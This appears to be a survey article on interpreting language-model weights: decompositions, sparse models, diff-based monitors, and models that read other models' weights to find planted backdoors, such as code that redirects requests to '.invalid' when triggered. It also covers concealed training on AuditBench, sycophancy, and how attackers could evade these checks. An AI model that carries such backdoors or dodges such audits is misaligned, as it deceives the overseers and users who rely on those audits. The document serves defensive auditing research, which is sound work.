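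In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) traced the mechanisms in a transformer they trained at Anthropic, which has one layer and 2.9 million weights. To make its MLP layer easier to read, they used a transcoder, a wider layer trained to imitate the original with only a few of its features active at a time. They then multiplied out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave 331 million virtual weights, all determined by about a hundredth as many numbers.

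The model correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN" at the end of "ACETYLCHOLINE". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. The attention path most strongly promotes "ely", and the MLP path most strongly promotes "ATION". The model ranks "E" first only because every path gives it a fairly high score.

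Turner and colleagues used two measures to separate useful weights from interference. A weight's effectiveness is how much the model's output probabilities would change, on average, without it. Its helpfulness is how much worse the predictions would become without it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Those weights all led to plausible capital-letter continuations, with "T" ranked first and "E" second.

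Sorting weights by size sometimes works too. For example, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text promote the Chinese full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters. But for a feature that fires on line breaks, the largest positive weights come from the token's position in the text. A reader who looked only at these weights would wrongly conclude that the feature depends on position, when in fact a second path through the attention layer cancels them almost exactly.

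When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of the virtual weights, the probability of the correct next token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% lowered it by about 7%. There were still too many weights left to read. In a random sample, 48% of the weights had a positive average effect on the predictions. They estimated that the most helpful 2.4% account for 90% of the total benefit, but that is still 8 million weights, more than the original model had.

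Neither measure can be calculated from the weights alone. Scoring effectiveness took about 537 million tokens of text, more than five times the amount used to train the model. This dependence on text makes rare behaviour hard to find. A connection that matters only when a secret trigger appears will look just like interference if the text doesn't contain the trigger.

### Tracing features from weights alone

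Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, deal with interference by ignoring all but the most extreme connections and then testing those. Their method, WeightLens, describes each transcoder feature by the tokens that activate it:

1. Multiply the feature's input direction by the embedding matrix. Keep tokens whose scores are at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model.
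2. Multiply the same direction by the output directions of features in earlier layers. Where a connection is at least 3 standard deviations from the average, add the tokens that describe the earlier feature.
3. Run the model on each candidate token and keep the token only if the feature activates.

Scoring the feature's output direction against the vocabulary can also identify the tokens the feature promotes, though the researchers had no way to validate these. The third step is necessary because some tokens will pass the first by chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one token in a vocabulary of 256,000 will score more than 4.5 standard deviations above the average.

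The method produced a validated description for 59% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B. The descriptions were at least as clear as those that language models write after seeing texts that activate a feature, but they more often missed other inputs that activate it. In Gemma and Llama, the middle layers had the fewest validated descriptions. Many features there depend on context rather than on any single token, so a list of tokens can't describe them. For such features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a second method that requires running the model on text, in their case 24 million tokens.

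WeightLens comes closer than most methods to reading weights alone, since it needs only short forward passes on single tokens to check its candidates. But it depends on a transcoder, which is trained on activations from a great deal of text. A feature's description is also a limited guide to the model's output. Changing one feature usually did little to shift the output in the direction its description implied, probably because other features have similar effects.

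### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Transcoders replace part of the model with an imitation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), which splits the original weights instead. It writes each matrix as a sum of parts plus a small remainder. Each part has one input direction and one output direction, as in SVD, but the directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.

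There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, so VPD searches for one in which the model needs few parts for each input. While it adjusts the parts, it also trains a second network to predict which of them each token requires. The unneeded parts must be removable in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output. This rule prevents some false readings. Suppose one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the score by 5, so VPD has to count both as needed. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the training uses random ones and also searches for those that change the output most.

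Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They split all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, which gave 9,972 parts in use. The model needed an average of 205 of these for each token. When they allowed the method half as many parts, or up to four times as many, the number in use stayed about the same. This suggests that the parts reflect structure in the model and not just the limit set on their number.

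Many of the parts have recognisable roles. One responds to "and", "or" and "but", and another to "it". In the second attention layer, a query part and a key part together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Studying each head separately would have divided this behaviour among the heads. The pair stood out in a calculation that used the weights and only one fact from data, the usual sign of each part's activation. Removing the query part from a running model greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, which confirmed the interpretation.

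Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes a more demanding test. One part of the model recognises the eyes of emoticons such as ":)" and "=(". The researchers changed that part's output direction to the unembedding vector for "o", and the edited model then completed every emoticon as a shocked face. They had predicted this change from their reading of that part, and they made the edit by hand, without training. The edit had few side effects on other text, but more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

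To measure how much of the model's behaviour the parts account for, Bushnaq and colleagues compare the split model with earlier stages of the original's training. With all the parts switched on but without the remainder, it predicts text as well as the original did after 82% of its training. With only the parts it supposedly needs for each token, it does as well as the original did after about 12%. Most of a model's improvement comes early in training, so the loss is smaller than the 12% suggests. The split model gives the correct next token about 20% less probability than the original does, or 27% less when the unneeded parts are set to random strengths.

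The weakest result is on the rule that unneeded parts must not matter. A 20-step search for a harmful combination of these parts was enough to make the output noticeably different, and after 160 steps the output did not resemble the original at all. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such search. Even so, an auditor could not treat "this part is not needed here" as a guarantee.

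VPD also requires running the model on large amounts of text to find the parts, and researchers label a part by looking at the texts for which the model needs it. If the model used a mechanism on none of these texts, VPD would have no basis for separating that mechanism from the rest.

### Training models with mostly zero weights

Another response to interference is to train models that have less of it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, force most of the weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then remove as much of the model as they can while it still does the task. The remaining part, called a circuit, is often small enough to draw on a whiteboard, and many of its neurons correspond to natural concepts.

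A zero weight cannot interfere with anything. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable. OpenAI's post with the same title adds that such models are extremely expensive to train and run, so developers are unlikely ever to train a leading model this way. The method also produces new models rather than explaining existing ones.

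A small circuit can also be misleading, because removing everything that a task does not strictly require may leave a route to the right answer that the full model doesn't normally use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' main experiments and found evidence of this. The circuits were as readable as originally reported, but they did not seem to match what the full models compute.

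Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has a short description that holds for all the text a model handles, not just for chosen tasks. They sampled weights from the MLP layers, set each one to zero in turn, ran the model, and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote about 100 short Python functions as candidate descriptions of those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

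To test a function, they put the weight back only at the places it picked out. A good function restores at least 75% of the weight's effect on the model's accuracy, while putting the weight back everywhere else restores at most 25%. The function also has to pick out no more than half of all tokens, since otherwise "everywhere" would be a perfect description. They chose the best function on one sample of text and tested it on others. The share of non-zero weights that passed was:

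| Model | Same text | One new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last row shows why descriptions need testing on new text. On the text that the functions came from, 12% of Pythia's weights seemed to have a good description, but almost none of the descriptions were reliable on other text. Many published readings of weights have never been tested this way.

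The sparse models did much better, particularly on the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter of which passed. In one neuron that responds to numbers, the functions for different input weights picked out one-, two- or three-digit numbers. But 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model had no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that more of the weights may be interpretable than this suggests, because a short Python function cannot easily express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". Their descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. Finding and checking the descriptions required many runs of the model.

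### Finding what fine-tuning added

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) applies SVD to the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base. In each layer, it takes the 20 strongest output directions from the change to the attention output matrix and another 20 from the change to the second MLP matrix. This requires no text or forward passes, but it does not identify the behaviour each direction represents.

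They then run the model and use the directions as a monitor. For every token, the monitor calculates the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It records the lowest and highest values that ordinary conversations produce for each direction. If a new input produces a value outside any of these ranges, the monitor flags the input and widens that range.

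False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more text. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the nth one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors that switch off their safety training, and on models that developers had trained to lose particular knowledge, a process called unlearning. In the unlearning tests, the monitor was supposed to flag questions about the removed topic.

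| What fine-tuning added or removed | Inputs detected | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors in LoRA adapters, five kinds | 100% for four kinds, 67% for one | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoors from full fine-tuning, three kinds | 93–100% | about 0.6% |
| Backdoors from reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
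| Unlearning of harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

The monitor caught only 67% of one kind of backdoor. The researchers think this is because the backdoor's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations, so they fell within the range the monitor treated as normal. The monitor did much better when they used other trigger words. The method also relies heavily on the base model. When applied to a model's full weights instead of their difference from the base model's, it worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

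The same directions can help an auditor find out what a developer trained a model to do. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three publicly available models and collected those with the most extreme values for each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised what the collected conversations had in common. In the Qwen model, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one or two in the others. Qwen also used emoji most often in a behavioural test, in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. However, none of OLMo's directions received a political label, although political content made up about 2 to 4% of its fine-tuning data. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this content may not have changed the model's behaviour.

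This kind of audit uses text to interpret directions found in the weights. If none of the million conversations contains a backdoor's trigger, the audit cannot reveal the backdoor, even if one of the directions belongs to it. The monitor is more likely to detect the backdoor once people are using the model, because an attacker has to include the trigger in the input to activate it.

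## Language models that read other models' weights

Analysing weights usually produces numbers or lists of tokens that someone then has to interpret. Language models interpret text quickly, so researchers have tried having one model read another's weights and describe what it finds. Some have trained a model for this task, and others have given the weights to a general-purpose model.

### A reader trained on tiny networks

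Kabra and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with 3 billion weights, to read the weights of transformers that have only about 2,000 each. Each of these transformers assigns a sequence of four tokens to one of ten classes. A learned layer turned each row of the transformer's matrices into a vector that Qwen could take as input, as it would a token. A tag showed which matrix the row came from. Qwen received new networks throughout training, so it could not memorise them.

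Qwen's first task was to simulate these networks, starting with single matrix multiplications. For about 2,000 training steps it did no better than guessing, and then its accuracy jumped from 10% to about 92%. But when it had to compute a whole MLP layer in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45%.

The cause was that Qwen had learned to ignore the MLP weights. This shortcut can work because an MLP layer only adds to the residual stream, so the result often resembles the input. If the input scores two classes 3 and 1, and the layer adds −0.5 and 0.4, the first class still scores higher, at 2.5 to 1.4. A classifier that ignored the MLP weights completely was right 45.1% of the time. Qwen reached 99% only with the matrix-by-matrix method, which takes five passes and leaves the other steps to ordinary code. That code could also have done the multiplications exactly, with far less computation. The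 result is useful mainly as evidence that a language model can learn to calculate with another network's weights.

For the second part, Kabra and colleagues trained Qwen to answer 17 fixed questions about a network, such as whether it has dead neurons or whether one pathway through its attention layer dominates. They gave many of the roughly 4,400 training networks harmless defects, such as added noise, units set to zero or enlarged attention matrices. None of these networks had a backdoor, though in the closest case one token pushed the network towards a particular class wherever it appeared. To test for backdoors, the researchers combined Qwen's answers to 13 of the questions into one score.

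The AUROC of 0.93 was for backdoors with the trigger in the first of the four positions. On a mixture of four kinds it was 0.81. For each kind, the AUROC of Qwen and of two simple statistics was:

| Backdoor | Total size of the weights | Strength of the attention pathway | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, trained to keep common statistics normal | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
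| Trigger in last position, mostly bypassing attention | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Trigger in first position, trained 50 times more weakly | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The attention statistic worked well on the attacks it suited but performed close to chance on the other two. Qwen was more consistent, although its training included no backdoors. But when it caught 94% of first-position backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. Some backdoors barely change the weights. One that Qwen missed scored −56.5, close to the −55.5 of a typical clean network.

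It is unclear how much the language model contributed. A short program can answer several of the questions, such as those about the size of a matrix, and Kabra and colleagues did not test whether a smaller detector trained on the same defects would do as well. Learning to simulate networks first improved detection of ordinary first-position backdoors but did not help overall, lowering the AUROC on the mixture from 0.81 to 0.73.

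### General-purpose models and lists of numbers

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could read, repair and write small networks from weights printed as text, without special training. They called this weight-space programming. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated their experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on new networks, and added controls. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, so it was not simply inventing a purpose for every network it was given.

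In one experiment, Claude had to name the Atari game that a network had learned to play using the 128 bytes of the console's memory as input. Claude was right in 14 of 20 attempts and identified three of the four games at least once. For Pong and Breakout, it found which bytes had unusually large weights, then recalled from published notes what those bytes store, such as the ball's position. It never identified Ms. Pac-Man, because it recalled no notes that matched the bytes it had found.

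Claude was also better at finding structure than at saying what it was for when it read three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on romanised Japanese and one on English. Kundu had removed the parts that link the models to characters. In all 15 attempts, Claude found the attention head that copies repeated patterns. It did this by multiplying the heads' matrices, much as Elhage and colleagues had done. But it also identified the training text as English every time, even for the models trained on Python and Japanese.

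GPT-6 Astra had failed in four attempts to tell from weights alone which of two versions of Google's Gemma 3 270M was sycophantic. Claude succeeded in all six attempts, on three pairs of models. It calculated that some late attention heads in one model of each pair copied answer labels such as "B" much more strongly than in the other, and inferred that this model was repeating the user's suggestion. The training task made such copying unusually easy to see. Kundu had also supplied the vocabulary and embedding matrix, which are needed for the calculation.

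Successful edits did not always require much understanding of the network. In the game MountainCar, a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. Kundu gave Claude a network that never reached the top, and Claude's best edit raised the network's success rate to 100% by changing 1.5% of its weights. But the edit inserted a textbook rule, "push in the direction you are moving", that overrode what the network had learned. Claude also raised the score of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, on a mathematics test from 6.7% to 58.1%. Claude was allowed 50 trial runs on batches of practice problems, so it was not working from the weights alone. Part of the gain came from scaling the model's final scores, which has the same effect as raising the temperature and by itself brought the test score to about 21%.

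*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) looked more closely at where Claude's answers come from. Claude Opus 5.5 was given the weights of image classifiers, each with about 125,000 weights, and no tools. It correctly inferred from statistics stored in two networks that their training had stopped after about three steps. It also recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs, partly because their outputs fell into two groups that matched the set's four vehicle classes and six animal classes.

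Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different outputs. Claude found the group in its new position but named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, so it mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. The output for trees responded to a green feature, and Claude labelled that output "frog". Claude mostly had only one attempt at each task, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader.

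The pattern is consistent with Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's finding that GPT-6 Astra did worst when an answer depended on data it had never received. A model that reads weights for an auditor has to handle unfamiliar behaviour, but these models tended to replace it with something well known.

### One page about a fine-tuned model

Printing every weight as text is impractical for larger models. Kundu's most compact listings used about 2.6 tokens per weight, so the 100 million weights that fine-tuning can change in the small Gemma model would take about 260 million tokens. Feeding in vectors, as Kabra and colleagues did, takes less space, but a larger model's weights still would not fit. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* calculates that even with 4,096 weights packed into each token position, the context window of Llama-3.1-8B would hold only 6.71% of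 the model's own weights.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), a script first reduces the weight difference to one page of text. In the paper's scenario, a team trusts its base model and pays a supplier to fine-tune it to write better code for web requests. The team writes a brief stating what the new version, called an update, should change. In the main test, the supplier has planted a backdoor. If the prompt contains a secret phrase, such as "the Beech trial", the code the model writes sends its request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

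The page has two tables of 40 rows, both based on scoring directions against the vocabulary. The first lists tokens that line up with the main directions of the weight difference in each layer. To make the second, the script takes 115 tokens from six sample answers, passes each token's embedding through the model's last MLP layer with the old and the new weights, and lists the five tokens whose scores rise most from old to new. On one backdoored update's page, the row for "test" lists five forms of "invalid". None of the 22 clean fine-tuned models made for comparison raised "invalid" for "test".

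The size of the change would not have revealed this backdoor. The row scored 9.9 for unusualness, and the most unusual rows in the clean comparison models scored between 5.8 and 14.2. The update is suspicious because it pushes the model towards writing something other than "test", which is how addresses in the sample tasks end.

GPT-6 Astra read the page, the brief and the six sample tasks, without tools. It listed up to three findings and gave a probability that the update did something security-relevant that the brief did not cover. Bulut counted any probability above 50% as a flag, and fixed the prompt, threshold and success criteria before creating the test models.

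GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates (85%) and described the change correctly in all 40. It flagged 7 of 320 clean updates (2.2%). It found fewer backdoors when fewer training examples contained the trigger, catching 15 of 16 when 22% of examples did but 11 of 16 when 4% did.

Bulut also checked what the verdicts depended on. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 backdoored updates when the rows that showed the redirect were removed from the page, but flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were removed. It flagged only 1 when the brief allowed this particular redirect, but 42 when the brief allowed a redirect to another domain. So the model was using the evidence and comparing it with the brief, which a detector that outputs only a score cannot do.

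In one control, Bulut made clean updates whose training answers contained ".invalid" addresses just as often, but only where the task asked for them. GPT-6 Astra rarely flagged these updates. However, only 2 of the 736 pages for these updates listed any form of "invalid", so this control barely tested whether the model could tell a harmless word from a hidden rule.

The method did much worse on changes that Bulut had not designed the page to show:

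| Hidden change | Updates flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to ".invalid" (main test) | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to ".example" | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| Extra callback address added to the request | 2 of 8 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Error check that no longer checks anything | 0 of 8 |

Google's Gemini 4 Argon proposed the callback address and the broken error check, so that Bulut did not choose all the tests. The groups are small, but the method seems to work best when a backdoor replaces one whole token with another at a place the page covers. In a brief trial on a larger model, with 1 billion weights, GPT-6 Astra flagged all 9 updates with the main backdoor and none of 27 clean ones.

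### A simple script and twelve forward passes

Most of this success may be due to the page rather than to the language model that read it. Bulut wrote a short script that looks for rows where a token from a web address raises a word absent from the sample answers. Like the language model, the script flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, but it also wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones, compared with the model's 7. Over a wider set of tests that included different briefs, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on updates that should be flagged and on those that should not) was 92.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 88.8% for the script, a difference that was not statistically significant.

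GPT-6 Astra has some practical advantages. It can follow instructions in plain English, and the same prompt worked on both sizes of model. The script's threshold did not work on the larger model, where it flagged 17 of 27 clean updates.

Running the model gave better results than reading its weights. In a check by Bulut that takes only twelve forward passes, the old and new models each process the six sample tasks and their answers once. A script then lists the tokens that are at least twice as probable under the new model as under the old one. From this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates and 1 of 160 clean ones. The improvement over the 40 of 47 flagged from weights could be chance (p = 0.07).

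The check works without the secret phrase because the backdoor raises the probability of "invalid" where "test" belongs even when the phrase is absent, though usually not enough for the new model to write it. An attacker who knew about the check could try to remove this effect through training. Bulut did not test attackers who adapt to either method. Having a language model read the page adds another risk, because the supplier controls the weights from which the script calculates the page and might find a way to influence the model reading it.

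In an earlier pilot by Bulut, a language model identified backdoored models much more reliably when it had a clean model for comparison. It received the weights and could write its own code to analyse them. Given a backdoored and a clean version of the small Gemma model side by side, it picked the backdoored one in 17 of 17 pairs. When it judged each model alone, it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models. It often detected the changed output but did not classify it as a backdoor without the trigger.

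### What a flag or a clean verdict is worth

The 2.2% false positive rate sounds low, but most updates are presumably clean. Suppose 1 update in 1,000 has a backdoor like the one in Bulut's main test, and the reader checks 100,000 updates:

- Of the 100 backdoored updates, it flags about 85 and misses 15.
- Of the 99,900 clean updates, it flags about 2,185 and passes 97,715.

Only 85 of the 2,270 flagged updates, or about 4%, are backdoored. The true false positive rate could also be higher than 2.2%. At Bulut's 95% upper bound of 4.07%, only about 2% of flagged updates would be backdoored. These percentages depend heavily on how common backdoors are. If 1 in 10 of a supplier's updates were backdoored, 81% of the flags would be correct at the 2.2% false positive rate.

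Flagging an update only when reading the weights and running the model both indicate a backdoor would remove most false alarms. The two checks both flagged 39 of the 47 backdoored updates. If their false alarms were unrelated, running the model would also flag only about 14 of the 2,185 clean updates flagged from the weights, and about 86% of the updates flagged by both checks would be backdoored. These estimates are rough because nobody has tested whether the false alarms are unrelated, and the false-alarm rate for running the model comes from a single false alarm in 160.

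An update that passes the weight check has about a 1 in 6,600 chance of being backdoored, down from 1 in 1,000 before the check. As with the statistical detectors, this figure holds only for backdoors like those in the test. If half the backdoors were of a kind the reader never catches, which may include one-character changes, the chance would be about 1 in 1,700.

### Why this reader failed on adapters

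Bulut also tested 96 LoRA adapters, half of them with the main backdoor. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 48 backdoored adapters from their weights. When it read the results of running the models, it flagged 41, so the adapters had learned the backdoor.

The page had left out the evidence. These adapters change only the attention matrices, but the second table covers only the last MLP layer, so that table was empty. The first table listed a form of the word "invalid" for only 7 of the 48 adapters, and GPT-6 Astra did not flag any of those 7.

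A trained classifier can succeed here because it does not need to find a meaningful word. The LoRA detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues learned from labelled examples to use statistics of the attention matrices, and it caught even adapters whose top tokens showed no sign of the planted response. Bulut's page contains no such statistics, and GPT-6 Astra had no labelled examples from which to learn how to interpret them.

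Nobody has run that classifier on Bulut's adapters, so it might fail on them too. Its output also doesn't show what an adapter does or whether a customer asked for the change.

### Models trained to describe weight changes

A language model can also learn to describe adapters in words, given enough examples. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe their own fine-tuning. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, works as follows:

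1. Fine-tune many copies of one base model, each to show a different known behaviour.
2. Train a single extra LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these copies, makes it answer a question about its behaviour correctly.
3. Add the same adapter to a new fine-tuned copy and ask it the question.

In the main experiment, Goel and colleagues trained each copy to bring up one topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a secret code. They trained the extra adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others by asking each one, without the code, "What topic have you been trained on?" A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with the extra adapter and 1.21 without it. Guessing the topic from the model's replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

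The fine-tuned model has to run to answer the question, so this is not static analysis. But it avoids the main weakness of behavioural testing, which is that someone needs to know the trigger. Goel and colleagues don't know whether the adapter learns to interpret the changed weights or the activations they produce.

The method did not carry over to other kinds of behaviour. An adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 at summarising news stories that a model had learned. The method also failed to reveal triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit secret code instead of the topic, the adapters got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. The researchers compare this to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of the input matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it might print "yes", but finding the input that makes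 it do so can be extremely hard.

Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that the method is also sensitive to how developers fine-tuned the model, for example how fast or for how long. One cause is that the adapter quickly memorises its training examples. To counter this, they created extra examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and combining their descriptions. With these examples, the share of behaviours that the models revealed rose by 4.7 percentage points on AuditBench, a collection of models trained to conceal what they have learned.

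*LoRAcles* trains separate language models, called readers, to take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. It fine-tunes adapters on small sets of documents, then trains the reader to answer questions about those documents from the weights, so training data is easy to produce in bulk. It used up to 100,000 adapters, for models as large as Llama-3.3-70B, and its readers achieved the best results so far on AuditBench. They even had some success at describing triggers that depend on a prompt's meaning.

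A control experiment on a similar reader, *LoRAcle*, suggests that such models use the weights. LoRAcle predicted most accurately when given the right fine-tuned model's weights, less accurately with random noise, and least accurately with the weights of a different fine-tuned model. But the readers in *LoRAcles* sometimes give fabricated answers, and so far they report only the most prominent changes, so they could easily miss a rare behaviour among many ordinary ones.

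## Whether weights can show that a dangerous capability is absent

Most methods for reading weights look for something in a network, but someone deciding whether to release a model often needs good evidence that the model can't do a particular dangerous thing, such as help a novice make a virus more contagious.

### What it means to lack a capability

A model that fails at a task may be unable to do it, or it may have had a poor prompt, lacked a useful tool or learned to refuse. Evaluators therefore distinguish a model's usual performance from the best performance anyone can get from it. They use the term "elicitation" for the prompting, tools and further training that bring out the best performance. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, because better prompts and tools raise models' scores.

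A precise definition of a dangerous capability has to specify a task, a success rate τ that would be worrying, the prompts and tools that users might supply, and a budget B for fine-tuning. B is zero if users can't retrain the model. Let s(f, p, t) be the success rate after fine-tuning f, with prompt p and tools t. The model lacks the capability if s(f, p, t) < τ for every combination in which f stays within B, and has it otherwise.

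Suppose the threshold τ is 30%, and a model succeeds 2% of the time when someone simply asks it, 12% of the time with a search tool, and 45% of the time after $500 of fine-tuning. If anyone can download the weights, the model has the capability. If users can reach it only through a service that doesn't allow fine-tuning, nobody has yet shown that it has the capability. The weights are the same in both cases, so a claim of absence also depends on what access people have to the model.

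The definition needs a limit on fine-tuning because, with enough data and computing power, someone could overwrite the weights completely and train almost any ability into a large network. The choice of tools also matters, because a model with access to a program that does the whole task would meet the definition while contributing nothing. Evaluators can allow for this by comparing people who have both the tools and the model with people who have only the tools.

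Each test measures the model's success rate for one combination of prompt, tools and fine-tuning. The best result so far is a lower limit on the maximum success rate, but showing that a capability is absent requires an upper limit. Testers can't try every combination, and even for a single one, a model that fails all N attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 3/N (at 95% confidence). An analysis of the weights might in principle cover every combination at once, which is why researchers might look there for proof that a capability is absent.

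### Why finding no mechanism proves little

To prove that a dangerous capability is present, an auditor needs to find only one mechanism for it and doesn't have to understand the rest of the network. She can use the mechanism to work out an input that should produce the behaviour, then run the model to confirm that it does. Finding no mechanism proves that the capability is absent only if her search would have found any mechanism that could produce the behaviour.

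A search of the weights can miss a capability if the network does the task in a way nobody expected. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The transformer used a method based on Fourier transforms, which amounts to adding angles. On the clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum, 420°, points in the same direction as 60°, which is 2. Researchers understood this method only after studying the trained network. An auditor who had searched the weights for ordinary addition and subtraction would have found neither, and might have concluded that the network couldn't add.

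A dangerous capability may also have no mechanism of its own. A model that can read documentation, write code, test guesses and correct its mistakes may be able to break into a computer network, but all of these skills are just as useful for harmless work. An auditor could find every one of them in the weights and still not know what the model could do by combining them over several hours.

An auditor could avoid searching for mechanisms if she had an argument that applied to every network of a given kind. Proofs about architectures are one example, but they mostly cover long serial calculations, and many no longer apply once a model can write out its reasoning. Other arguments could be based on how much information the weights can store or how much computation went into training them.

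### How much a model can store

A file of n bits can take at most 2ⁿ different values, so a model with N 16-bit weights can't store more than 16N bits of arbitrary information, however its developer trained it. The practical limit seems to be lower. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented biographies and estimated that the models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings and estimated a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight.

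These limits can show that a small model doesn't contain all of a large collection of facts. A model with 10 million 16-bit weights holds at most 160 million bits. It can't contain a code book of a billion random 40-bit entries, which would take 40 billion bits. It could still contain 4 million of the entries, and the limit doesn't show which ones.

Dangerous knowledge can take up far less space than a code book. A laboratory protocol of 5,000 words has about 30,000 characters, and English text compresses to roughly one bit per character, so the protocol would take about 30,000 bits to store. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, a model with 7 billion weights can store about 14 billion bits, enough for more than 400,000 such protocols. Knowing a model's total capacity therefore doesn't help determine whether it has stored a particular protocol.

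Storage limits are even less informative about skills. A table of the products of every pair of ten-digit numbers would have about 10²⁰ entries, but a program for long multiplication takes only a few lines. A model can also use information it has never stored if a user or search tool puts it in the prompt.

### Training compute as a stand-in

Some laws and proposals use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, to decide which models need extra scrutiny. A common threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Compute is easy to state as a single number, and for years models trained with more of it were usually more capable. One could therefore argue that a model trained with little compute is probably too weak to be dangerous.

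Figures from Anthropic weaken this argument. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The count includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) notes on the forum LessWrong. Because Kaplan said only "most", the largest models may still have exceeded the threshold.

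Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, warned that relying only on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, adds that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. But any fixed threshold will become outdated, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation, a trend that Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later.

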